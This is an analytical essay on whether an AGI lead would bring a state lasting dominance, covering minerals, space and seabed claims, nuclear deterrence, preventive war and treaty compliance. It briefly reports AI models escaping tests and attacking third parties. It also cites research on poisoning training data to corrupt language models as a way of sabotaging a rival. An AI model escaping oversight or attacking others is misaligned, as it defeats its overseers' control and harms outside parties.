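A shortage of refineries, rather than ore, limits the supply of rare earths and gallium. China was the largest producer of 39 of the 77 minerals in USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026), but its shares of world reserves were much smaller than its shares of output. It also makes about 94 percent of rare-earth magnets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*. China's advantage here is mostly industrial, so other countries could copy it if they had the time and were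 willing to pay.

Copper supply could physically limit growth. If mining rose to ten times its present level, today's reserves would last just over four years, and all the copper that geologists have identified or expect to find would last about 22. Even without an AGI boom, the IEA expects mines now operating or planned to fall 25 percent short of demand in 2035. Aluminium can replace copper in power cables, and old copper can be recycled, so a shortage wouldn't stop growth. Chile and Peru could become much richer, but they would have less power to cut off the leader's supply, because each mines less than a quarter of the world's copper.

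Fuel supplies can depend on shipping lanes as well as on deposits. When war closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, the IEA's members released more oil from their reserves than ever before. The closure also delayed shipments of sulphur, which refiners need to make the sulphuric acid they use to process copper, nickel and rare earths. China then restricted its exports of the acid.

Solar power would make the leader less dependent on fuel. Trammell and Korinek put the world's energy use at less than one five-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. If solar panels covered a tenth of all land and turned a fifth of the light into electricity, they would supply about 30 times as much energy as people use now. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in about five years. Sunny land would then be valuable, but the United States and China both have large deserts.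 Germany and Japan do not, so they would depend more on other countries for energy.

### China's export controls, 2023 to 2026

China has used its position in refining against the United States, whose economy is larger. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. Many observers saw the ban as retaliation for tighter American controls on chip technology, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025, after President Trump announced worldwide tariffs, China imposed export controls on seven rare earths.

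In October China added five more and extended its rules to goods made in other countries. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) reports that these rules would have covered any technology in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the value. The IEA estimates that full enforcement would have put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That is the value of the cars, electronics and other goods that use the metals, so it overstates the income that countries would have lost.

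Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. He and President Xi then agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. China suspended the October rules for a year and later suspended the gallium ban for about as long. In return, the United States reportedly delayed a rule that would have extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). The April controls stayed in force, but China began issuing general licences to some exporters.

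When the truce was about to expire in November 2026, China extended it by only two months, to January 10, 2027, as The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. It suspended the gallium ban until January 27, but a separate ban on sales to American military users stayed in force. American officials were complaining that China had not kept its promises on minerals, and later that month Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

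China's threat probably helped it win a concession, but it is hard to say how much, because each side was threatening the other and China gave something up too. Trump still refused to sell China the newest Nvidia AI chips, although Beijing may not have pressed for them, since it had barred its own largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI processors.

The gallium ban also failed to cut off American buyers. Although it was in force for most of 2025, American imports of the metal more than doubled that year, to about 25 tonnes, and the average price rose by about 30 percent. Importers presumably bought from other countries, some of which may have been reselling Chinese metal. To cut off a determined buyer, a supplier has to police all its other customers, and the October rules on foreign-made goods would have been a step toward doing so.

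Carrying out such a threat costs the supplier little. The world's output of raw gallium in 2025 was worth about half a billion dollars at the American import price. Countries much poorer than China can also move a market this small. Cobalt prices rose about 130 percent in 2025 and early 2026, largely because the Democratic Republic of the Congo restricted exports.

### Whether AGI would end the dependence

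The leader could find a substitute, open a new source, or use a stockpile until either was ready. Johnston says that rare earths have substitutes in many uses, but that these generally work less well. Schnebele finds no effective substitute for gallium-based chips in many military systems. AGI might well design better materials, but someone would still have to make and test them and build a plant to produce them. Faster design would do little to shorten those steps.

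New refineries would probably help sooner, because engineers already know how to build them. AGI could supply much of the expertise that China tried to keep at home by banning exports of its processing technology in 2023. It would help less with equipment. The IEA finds only one supplier outside China for the equipment used in an important step of making high-performance magnets, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones. Operating costs are also about 50 percent higher outside the dominant country, mainly because of energy and raw materials, so replacing workers with robots would close only part of the gap.

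The United States increased its production of rare-earth compounds and metals from 95 tonnes in 2022 to about 8,900 in 2025, a third of what it used. Magnet manufacturing is progressing more slowly. Outside the dominant supplier, mines are on course to produce about three times as much magnet material by 2035 as the planned magnet factories could use. Analysts also expect output at Mountain Pass, the main American mine, to fall from 51,000 tonnes to 48,000 in 2026, according to S&P Global (2026).

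Money is not the main obstacle to diversifying mineral supplies. The IEA estimates that diversifying the supply of magnet rare earths would cost about $60 billion over ten years, or roughly 0.2% of one year's US GDP. A stockpile of 11 high-risk materials would cost all importing countries combined less than $900 million a year. Private companies have little reason to pay for this themselves, because a new refinery has to compete with cheaper Chinese supplies whenever China chooses to sell.

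A stockpile also runs down faster in a booming economy. A supply that would last two years at today's rate of use would last about 15 months if consumption doubled every year.

AGI would therefore probably shorten the dependence without ending it at once. A supplier's leverage would be greatest in the first few years, before the leader had built its industrial base and replaced the supplier. That leverage would work mainly against an American lead, because China would already own the refineries if it reached AGI first.

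### Claiming the sun

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and nobody owns the rest. In his Forethought essay, Davidson gives a second argument for lasting dominance, which is that a country with a temporary lead could use it to take this unclaimed energy. If raw materials didn't run out, economic output could rise by a factor of about a billion.

In the modest version of the argument, countries claim space resources in proportion to their output. This could make an existing lead permanent, though it wouldn't make any country dominant. Suppose a country produces 90 percent of world output because it has better technology, but holds only 25 percent of the Earth's land and minerals. When its technology reaches physical limits, other countries catch up, and its share of output may fall towards 25 percent. But if it has already claimed 90 percent of the sun's energy, the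 others will have only the remaining 10 percent, even if they match its technology.

In the stronger, winner-takes-all version, a country with 60 percent of world output takes more than 90 percent of the new resources, which makes it dominant. Davidson leaves open whether this could happen. Other countries might foresee the outcome and resist, or the leader might persuade them that it would respect their sovereignty.

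A leading country's share of the sun's energy would depend heavily on how fast solar collectors could copy themselves. Two otherwise equal countries might start nine months apart, with each keeping whatever places around the sun it fills first. If the number of collectors doubles every year, the first country gets 63 percent of the energy. If it doubles every month, the first country gets 99.8 percent. One country would therefore take nearly everything only if it had both a long lead and very fast doubling, the same combination it would need to outgrow the rest of the world on Earth.

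It would also take time, because going from today's energy use to the sun's entire output requires at least 42 doublings. The followers would have more than four decades to catch up or object at one doubling a year, or three and a half years at one a month. A leader could shorten the wait by taking the best sites first, but those claims would be worth little unless others respected them.

### What the Outer Space Treaty forbids

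The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 should stop states from claiming territory in space. Article II bars national appropriation of outer space, including the moon and other celestial bodies, by claim of sovereignty, use or occupation, or any other means. More than a hundred states have joined, including the United States, China and Russia. The treaty also makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, so a government can't simply have a private firm make the claim instead.

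The treaty is much less clear about material that someone has removed. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own and sell whatever they extract from an asteroid or the moon, but disclaims sovereignty over the place it came from. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States began signing with partner countries in 2020, hold that extraction is not in itself national appropriation. Supporters compare extraction to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean.

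The comparison works for a few tonnes of ice but fails if one country mines everything worth having, because that looks a lot like appropriation by use, which Article II explicitly prohibits. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have settled the matter by making the moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, under an international regime. Fewer than 20 states belong to it, and the United States, China and Russia are not among them.

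Sunlight is an even harder case. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, a country that launches a solar collector keeps ownership and jurisdiction. It could put up billions of collectors without claiming any territory and leave little light for anyone else. Other states could argue that this amounted to occupation, but the treaty has no court to decide the question and no inspectors in orbit. Any party can also withdraw on one year's notice.

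### The American dispute over the seabed

The deep seabed has stricter rules and a stronger institution to administer them. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction is also the common heritage of mankind. The International Seabed Authority issues exploration contracts and is supposed to share the benefits of mining among states. About 170 parties belong to the convention, but the United States does not, largely because it objected to the original mining rules. Later changes met many of its objections, but the Senate never approved the treaty.

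Congress had already passed a seabed mining law in 1980. Under it, the US government claims the right to license its citizens to mine in international waters as a freedom of the high seas, again without claiming the seabed itself. In April 2025 Trump ordered the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to issue those licences faster. China and the secretary-general of the International Seabed Authority objected.

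The Metals Company, a Canadian firm with an American subsidiary, applied within days. It had turned to the American process after talks on the Authority's mining code stalled, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026). The company first asked to mine about 25,000 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed and has since raised that to 65,000, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor* (2026). In May 2026 NOAA certified the company's application to explore another 122,000 square kilometres, an area larger than South Korea. The company estimates that this area holds about a billion tonnes of nodules containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese.

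Other companies are following. *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) describes one that passed an early stage of the review in June. But the first mining permit was still pending in November, when The Metals Company expected a decision by mid-December, according to *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (Marine Technology News, 2026).

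So far, most of the delay has come from American procedure. NOAA has to prepare environmental reviews and invite public comment. The Center for Biological Diversity and other conservation groups sued the agency in September for withholding documents, according to the Center's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The groups are asking a court to enforce the 1980 law rather than the treaty that most of the world has signed.

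The convention has not stopped the United States from preparing to mine the seabed. This is weaker evidence about treaties in general than it seems, because the United States never accepted the convention. It has accepted the space treaty, but interprets it in a way that suits its companies. The two cases suggest that anyone drafting rules for a future AGI leader would face a difficult choice. The leader may reject strict rules, but rules vague enough for it to accept may not settle what it can take.

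The convention can still make mining less profitable. It bars its parties from recognising rights to seabed minerals acquired outside its rules, which could put off foreign buyers, banks and refiners. The effect on the United States depends on how much it needs them. Nodules must be refined, and Indonesia leads the world in refining nickel, while China leads in cobalt and copper. An AGI leader with its own refineries and a huge home market could lose little if the rest of the world refused to recognise its rights.

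## Whether the leader could turn wealth into coercion

An AGI leader might be rich enough to ignore other states' objections to its seabed mining but still unable to make those states do what it wanted. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. He names five ways it could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over AI, and downstream political effects.

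### Five ways AGI could shift power

Growth lets a state buy more weapons without straining its economy. In the earlier illustration, the leader's output was 8.8 times the follower's after ten years. If the leader then spent 3 percent of its output on its military, the follower would have to spend 26 percent of its own to match it, a share hardly any country could sustain in peacetime. But the leader would first need shipyards and missile factories, which take years to build.

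AGI could also help a state influence what foreigners believe. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that it could win them over. In his view, social media have mostly split democratic publics into groups with incompatible accounts of the facts and made people less willing to trust anyone. He expects AGI to make this worse. A leader could weaken a rival society this way, but the distrust would extend to the leader's own messages.

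New military capabilities might include better drones or ways of breaking into an opponent's command systems. Fearon points out that a brilliant design still needs factories, training and thousands of decisions by organisations with conflicting interests. He also guesses that better surveillance and targeting would help defenders more, because attackers have to cross open ground. If both sides might have hacked each other's systems, neither could be sure a complicated operation would work, which should make both more cautious. A leader that could disable an enemy's systems while keeping its own secure would have a much bigger advantage, at least for a while, but Fearon doesn't know whether that is realistic.

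Loss of control would probably hurt the leader first, since the leader would be using the most powerful systems most widely. In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller wrote that AI taking over military forces and starting wars by itself was unlikely and avoidable in the near term. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* points out that American companies' models have since escaped from tests and attacked third parties. These incidents fall far short of commanding an army, but they give governments a reason to keep such systems away from weapons, which would reduce the military value of a lead.

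The political effects are the hardest to predict, because they could strengthen the leader or weaken it. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society. Without them, a government might be too busy with unrest at home to use its wealth abroad. CNAS also advises Washington to offer other countries AGI without unnecessary constraints on their choices. Withholding AGI or imposing such constraints could drive customers to the leader's rival.

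### Why a much richer state still couldn't invade

The biggest limit on military coercion is that some followers have nuclear weapons. A state has a secure second strike if enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to hit back. To overcome a secure second strike, the leader would need to destroy practically every weapon before launch, or stop practically every one that survived. Fearon argues that AGI would not enable the leader to do either.

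In a disarming strike, the attacker has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at almost the same moment. Thousands of machines have to work the first time, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. Simulations don't solve this, because there are no real attacks to check them against. The defender can also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, put submarines in large inland lakes, or decide its movements by coin toss, which no amount of intelligence can predict.

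Suppose the follower has 300 warheads and the attack has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the failures are independent, three warheads survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 5 percent. If missile defences then stop 90 percent of the survivors, the chance that none gets through rises to 74 percent. The leader would still have about a one in four chance of losing at least one city. Real failures would often be connected, since one software fault could spare a whole fleet of submarines. The leader also couldn't be sure that the 99 percent figure was right.

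Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can overwhelm the sensors. Even a defence that stopped every missile would not stop a bomb delivered by underwater drone or smuggled in by boat. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

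Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and a population 7 percent the size of America's and 2 percent the size of China's. Neither great power could safely invade it, and the United States has not managed to make it give up its nuclear programme. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker one. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can win. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment discuss Russia as a similar case. American conventional forces are far superior, but when Russia cares enough about an issue, it can threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear escalation.

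Nuclear weapons protect a follower most when its vital interests are at stake. A government can credibly threaten nuclear war to stop an invasion, but it can hardly do so to get cheaper AI services or more votes in a body that sets technical standards. The leader could therefore still press a nuclear-armed follower hard on lesser matters like these, which many treaties cover.

### How an AI lead might undermine deterrence

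Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost, not physics, has kept disarming strikes out of reach. The argument rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side must spend to neutralise a weapon with what the other side spent on it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, missile defence is uneconomic. But if the leader's AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the follower still paid $1 million per missile, the leader could afford to out-build the follower.

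The leader could then pursue several huge projects at once. Radar satellites would search for mobile launchers and submarine wakes, underwater drones would track the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors would be stationed in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this could cut the expected deaths from a disarming strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral inhibition against launching one.

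This is a good answer to many of Fearon's countermeasures, because extra decoys and submarines help only if the follower can add them more cheaply than the leader can defeat them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, makes a similar argument and concludes that nuclear weapons would protect a state without a comparable AI base only temporarily.

Pimpale's cost estimates are the weak part of his argument. He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. That would cut the price of his $10 million interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile, but his example needs a hundredfold reduction. Even a tenfold reduction looks ambitious given his own evidence. Research and administration account for roughly 50 to 70 percent of spending at the two rocket companies he examines. If AI did all of that work for free and production costs stayed the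 same, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three.

Pimpale argues that production would get cheaper too. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers development and testing. Such savings are plausible for specialised components, but the example doesn't show that whole weapons systems would become ten times cheaper.

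Lower costs also wouldn't let anyone test a disarming strike, so a cautious government would probably still not risk one. The danger might come earlier, from a follower that thought its deterrent was failing. Pimpale expects such a state to build more weapons, prepare to launch them at shorter notice, or target its rival's chips and data centres. Fearon agrees that an arms race to restore deterrence could be dangerous, so he and Pimpale disagree less about the transition than about its outcome.

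### Countries without nuclear weapons

Only nine states have nuclear weapons. The others can't take part in Fearon's auction unless an ally bids for them, so a military lead would work against them much as it always has. Fearon gives the example of Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. An AGI leader with better drones and far more factories might defeat a non-nuclear neighbour quickly, or the neighbour might give in without a fight.

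A nuclear ally helps only if it would risk nuclear war for another country. It will usually care less about that country's territory than the country itself does, which puts it at a disadvantage in the auction. The ally may also be the AGI leader. Germany and Japan rely on American nuclear protection, which does not shield them from American pressure, and Washington could make that protection conditional on their cooperation.

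Some of these countries might build nuclear weapons themselves. Fearon thinks AGI might make nuclear or at least radiological weapons easier to obtain. But a country that started a weapons programme after the leader had pulled ahead would be vulnerable until it finished.

### Why a follower might attack while it still can

Even if nobody can disarm the follower today, it may fear what the leader could do later. The leader could offer a generous settlement now but would have a reason to revise the terms once it was stronger. This is a commitment problem, which Fearon used to explain war in 1995. The political scientist Robert Powell showed in 2006 how large, rapid shifts in power cause it. A state wages preventive war when it thinks fighting now is better than fighting later from a weaker position.

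Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 to the follower each year. The follower values each year's benefit at 90 percent of the previous year's, so having the whole stake forever is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. It would win a war with probability 0.5 now, but with probability 0.05 from next year on. Before the costs of war, its choices are worth:

War now = 0.5 × 10 = 5

Peace = 1 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 10) = 1.45

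The 1 is what the follower receives if the leader gives up the entire stake this year, which is the most it can offer. From next year, the follower can expect only what it could get by fighting. Peace is therefore possible only if war would cost the follower more than 3.55 years' worth of the stake. If the leader used the cost of a later war to leave the follower with nothing after the first year, that threshold would rise to 4 years' worth.

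The example assumes that the winner of a war keeps the whole stake permanently, that both sides know the odds, and that nobody outside can enforce a deal. It also assumes that the leader can't offer anything besides the stake, and that the follower's chances collapse within a year. That last assumption makes a big difference:

| Follower's chance of winning next year (0.5 now) | Minimum cost of war for peace, in years of the stake |
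|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 1.30 |
| 0.20 | 2.20 |
| 0.05 | 3.55 |

If the follower's chances of winning fell by five percentage points a year, they would reach 5 percent after nine years, and the leader could offer the follower enough to keep the peace every year, even if war cost nothing. The leader would end up just as dominant, but the follower would never have enough reason to attack. Very fast growth is therefore more dangerous than slow growth that leads to the same gap.

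A promise the leader could not break would also work. If the follower could count on 45 percent of the stake every year after the first, peace would be worth 5.05 to it, slightly more than a war that cost nothing.

Nuclear weapons easily make war expensive enough if the stake is modest. If the stake is worth 5 percent of the follower's yearly output, war has to cost more than about 18 percent of one year's output. A one-in-ten chance of a nuclear exchange that destroyed two years' worth of output would have an expected cost of 20 percent of a year's output. A secure second-strike capability also keeps the follower's prospects from falling as far, because the leader still can't conquer it.

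Both effects weaken if the follower expects to lose its deterrent. The country's independence is then at stake, and its leaders may value that far more than 5 percent of output. They might accept a terrible risk now to avoid being defenceless later.

### Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

A follower could also attack the leader's AI without starting an all-out war. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state's AI project threatened to give it overwhelming power, rivals could sabotage the project by secretly corrupting its training or, at the extreme, by bombing its data centres. A state that expected this would have less reason to pursue such a project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that sabotage is easy enough that the superpowers are already in this position.

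In the example above, sabotage that permanently stopped the shift in power would leave the follower with a bargaining position worth about 5 instead of 1.45. A one-year delay would gain it much less, at most about 0.86, because its position would still collapse afterwards. The follower therefore has reason to take a serious risk on sabotage only if the damage would last.

Rivals' ability to sabotage the leader might not last. Mueller notes that the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively. Pimpale warns that sabotage has to come early, because a leader that is far enough ahead will already have trained very capable systems. Corrupting the training data may be easier than bombing. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* cites research showing that the number of poisoned samples needed to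 corrupt a language model hardly rises with the amount of training data. Still, a developer that discovered the corruption could retrain the model.

Data centres are vulnerable to physical attack. Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and debris from a drone damaged another in Bahrain, causing regional outages. But neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, so the attacks are weak evidence of whether anyone would dare to bomb data centres in the United States or China.

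Covert attacks are harder to deter. Mueller points out that threats of retaliation have little force against a state that expects to stay hidden, and that an attack needing few resources can be tempting even with a tiny chance of success. The follower may not mind retaliation against its own AI projects either, since it has less to lose. But attacks small enough to hide will often do less damage.

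The follower also has to know when to strike. Other states can detect a nuclear test, but training a decisive AI system may look much like training an ordinary one. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists the difficulty of observing such thresholds among the main differences between AI and nuclear weapons. A state might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

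American analysts discuss sabotage too, in case China gets ahead. According to TechRadar, Stokes wrote that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and that attacks with missiles and bombs would be the most dangerous option. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called such talk "indistinguishable from terrorism" and noted that both countries have nuclear weapons. It also expressed concern that the ideas could become official policy, although CNAS is a private think tank. The editorial suggests that discussing sabotage openly may frighten the other side more than restrain it, though a single editorial doesn't show what Chinese leaders think.

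### What leaders believe about AGI

A follower decides whether to attack based on its own forecast, the 0.05 in the example, which could be badly wrong. Mueller argues that beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how fast it arrives or what it can really do. So even if Fearon is right that a disarming strike will remain impossible, a government that disagreed with him might start a war to prevent such a strike.

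In the exercises that Predd and colleagues ran, participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. In six runs of one scenario, participants learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Those who worried most about the safety of AI were more willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. The participants did not have to live with the consequences of their choices, so real governments might be more careful.

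Chinese leaders may not think they are in a race that someone can win outright. According to CNAS, AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but doesn't guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let Americans build AGI first and then make better use of it than they do. China would then want to spy on American laboratories but not sabotage them, because sabotage would destroy what it hoped to copy.

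Mueller therefore advises the leader not to oversell AGI's military potential. He admits that the US government has limited influence over this, since AI companies attract investment by overselling it. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly describes preventive conflict as unlikely if policymakers accept that military and political realities limit what AGI can achieve.

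### RAND's Rideout proposal

Governments can also make an attack less rewarding. Mueller describes three ways: protecting the targets, threatening to retaliate, or making peace more attractive. These can conflict. A data centre that can survive sabotage is a less tempting target, but a rival that was counting on sabotage as a last resort will feel less secure. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on each side's AI projects remaining vulnerable to sabotage.

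Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy puts resilience first. The United States would make its AI industry better able to withstand attacks and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. They draw on the Cold War, when a state that could ride out a nuclear strike and still retaliate had less reason to fire first. The strategy aims to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options open as possible, whoever gets there first. It doesn't aim to win the race or slow it down.

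The proposal makes most sense for a country that might fall behind. In the example, if better defences raised the follower's chance of winning next year from 0.05 to 0.30, the cost of war needed to keep the peace would drop from 3.55 to 1.30. The follower could then wait to see what AGI really did. The benefits are less clear if the United States is ahead, because resilience would also protect the project that worries China. Resilience would also cost money, and Mueller expects private companies to resist measures that make them less efficient unless someone convinces them of the need.

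In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between the United States and China. This combination could ease fears that resilience alone does not, but a leader that promised restraint before its breakthrough might have little reason to keep the promise afterwards.

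## Why states keep treaties, and what a large gap in power changes

States keep most of their treaties even though nobody can force them to. Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) quotes the lawyer Louis Henkin's claim that nearly every nation keeps nearly all of its obligations nearly all of the time. Political scientists disagree about why. The reason matters for a state that leads in AGI, because a state that keeps treaties only out of fear of retaliation might stop once it no longer feared it.

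### When keeping an agreement pays

Keohane assumes that governments are selfish and asks why they would ever obey a rule that they could gain by breaking. His main answer is that they deal with the same partners year after year, so they have to weigh today's gain from cheating against what the others will do afterwards. He makes this argument in words. Game theorists usually express it as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two states decide each year whether to keep an agreement. Four quantities matter to each of them:

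- **T**, the temptation, is what a state gets in a year when it cheats and the other side doesn't.
- **R**, the reward, is what it gets in a year when both keep the agreement.
- **P**, the punishment, is what it gets each year after the agreement has collapsed. This is its outside option.
- **δ** (delta) is how much next year's payoff is worth to it compared with this year's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

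Suppose that any cheating ends the agreement for good. Keeping it forever is worth R/(1 − δ), while cheating now is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 0.5, so a state keeps the agreement if it values next year at least half as much as this one. If an AGI leader's payoff without the agreement (P) rises to 2.8, the threshold rises to 0.91. If it rises above 3, the leader does better without the agreement, however much it values the future.

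The last column below supposes that a government values each year at 90 percent of the one before. It gives the longest time that cheating could go unpunished before it became worthwhile:

| Outside option (P) | Minimum δ | Longest delay before punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 6.6 years |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3.8 years |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 2.1 years |
| 2.8 | 0.91 | 11 months |
| 3 or more | None | None |

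Getting richer doesn't raise the threshold by itself. If growth adds 100 to T, R and P, or multiplies all three by ten, the threshold is still 0.5. The threshold rises when the leader stops needing the agreement, because P then increases to the level of R while cheating remains as tempting as before. For example, a country that has built its own refineries loses less when a minerals agreement collapses.

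Keohane thinks the most important thing institutions do is provide information. They set standards against which governments can judge one another, and their staff can give every member the same facts. The table shows why this would matter even more with an AGI leader. Inspectors who take two years to uncover a violation are fast enough when the outside option is 2, but too slow when it is 2.8. Secret AI training would be especially hard to spot.

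The follower must also decide whether to comply with the agreement. If it knows that the leader will leave in five years, it has no reason to comply in the final year, when compliance can no longer bring any later benefit. The leader can foresee this, so it has no reason to comply the year before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the present. An uncertain departure does much less damage. With P at 1 and δ at 0.9, the follower would still comply if the chance of an open withdrawal were as high as 44 percent a year.

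### What others could do to a leader that cheated

A government that breaks one agreement may lose benefits under another. In Keohane's example, a country wants to protect its makers of nuts and bolts with import quotas that break the trade rules, but holds back because it also wants other countries to buy its semiconductors. If breaking one treaty would lose the leader 0.5 a year in its other dealings, its outside option falls from 2.8 to 2.3 and the threshold from 0.91 to 0.74.

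Retaliation is often weak, though, because it also hurts the country that retaliates. Keohane notes that members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main trade treaty of the time, had used its retaliation clauses only once, without success. He puts more weight on reputation, because a government known for breaking promises will get worse terms in future agreements, or no agreement. But he adds in a footnote that reputation restrains a state only if others can see what it does and can still retaliate effectively.

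Both conditions might fail for an AGI leader. It could hide much of its research, and followers with a small fraction of its output could do little to hurt it. Keohane's argument therefore suggests that the leader would keep its agreements as long as it depended on foreign factories and minerals, and perhaps somewhat longer out of habit.

Keohane does expect habit to help institutions last. Setting up an institution is hard, so governments may keep one they find unsatisfactory because replacing it would be harder. Officials from different countries also get to know each other and exchange information. Institutions are therefore easier to maintain than to create, which is how Keohane explains why the trade and monetary organisations of the 1940s outlived the American dominance that produced them. But American dominance faded over decades. A state leading in AGI could move far ahead of others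 within a few years, and what it could then gain by acting outside an old organisation might easily justify the effort of replacing it.

Agreements to share AI research have a further problem. Keohane points out that the countries keenest to join research-sharing schemes have much to gain and little to give. Strong states have less reason to join, and the schemes fail without them. Followers would be eager for access to an AGI leader's discoveries, but they would need to offer something other than research in return.

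Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, argues that Keohane and others greatly overestimate what institutions can do. As a realist, he sees world politics as a competition for power among states that can't trust one another and have no government above them. He writes that institutions "largely mirror the distribution of power in the system". Strong states write the rules to suit themselves, so when they obey a rule, they are probably doing what they would have done without it. On this view, treaties from before AGI would give way to new ones that reflected the leading state's power.

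Mearsheimer also argues that governments care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with their rivals. If two powers each had an output of 100, one might refuse a deal that brought it 5 and its rival 10, because it would fall behind. He thinks cheating is especially dangerous in military agreements, since new weapons can shift the balance of power quickly and give the cheater a chance of decisive victory.

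His argument about relative gains may apply less to a leader that is already far ahead. In the earlier illustration, the leader's output after ten years was 1,181 and the follower's was 134. A deal worth 10 to each would lower the ratio only from 8.8 to 8.3, which the leader could easily accept. It would be much more reluctant to share technology that let the follower grow faster. So concern about relative gains might block agreements during a close race, then matter less for ordinary trade or aid once the race was over.

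In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) ask why major states would invest in institutions that made no difference. Mearsheimer's explanation is that American policymakers dislike realism for ideological reasons. Keohane and Martin find this hard to accept, and it is in tension with his own assumption that states think strategically about their survival. But the investment doesn't show that institutions restrain powerful states, because a powerful state might invest in an institution that restrains everyone else.

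### Coordinating and restraining

Under many rules, unlike those discussed so far, the leader has nothing to gain by cheating. An airline gains nothing by flying at an altitude that air traffic controllers have assigned to another plane. In such cases, T is no larger than R in the formula, so the threshold is zero or below and even a very impatient state keeps the rule. Keohane notes that these states also have every reason to be honest with each other about their intentions.

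Rules that coordinate states should therefore survive a large gap in power better than rules that restrain them. A cap on the computing power used to train AI is a rule of restraint, because a state that secretly exceeds it may get better AI than its rivals. Radio frequencies mostly need coordination, because a transmitter in a small country can drown out a neighbour's signals no matter how rich the neighbour is.

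States can still quarrel over which rule to adopt. Stephen Krasner, who studied global communications, found that the main disputes there were about dividing the benefits. States were choosing among points on the Pareto frontier, the set of agreements in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Suppose a leader and a follower need a common technical standard, and each has designed its own:

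| Outcome | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the leader's standard | 4 | 2 |
| Both use the follower's standard | 2 | 4 |
| No common standard | 1 | 1 |

Either standard is better for both countries than none. Suppose the leader's home market grows so large that the leader gets 2.5 without a common standard. It will no longer accept the follower's standard, which gives it only 2. The follower will accept the leader's standard, because 2 is better than 1. Neither country then gains by leaving, so the agreement holds without inspectors, even though the leader gets most of the benefit.

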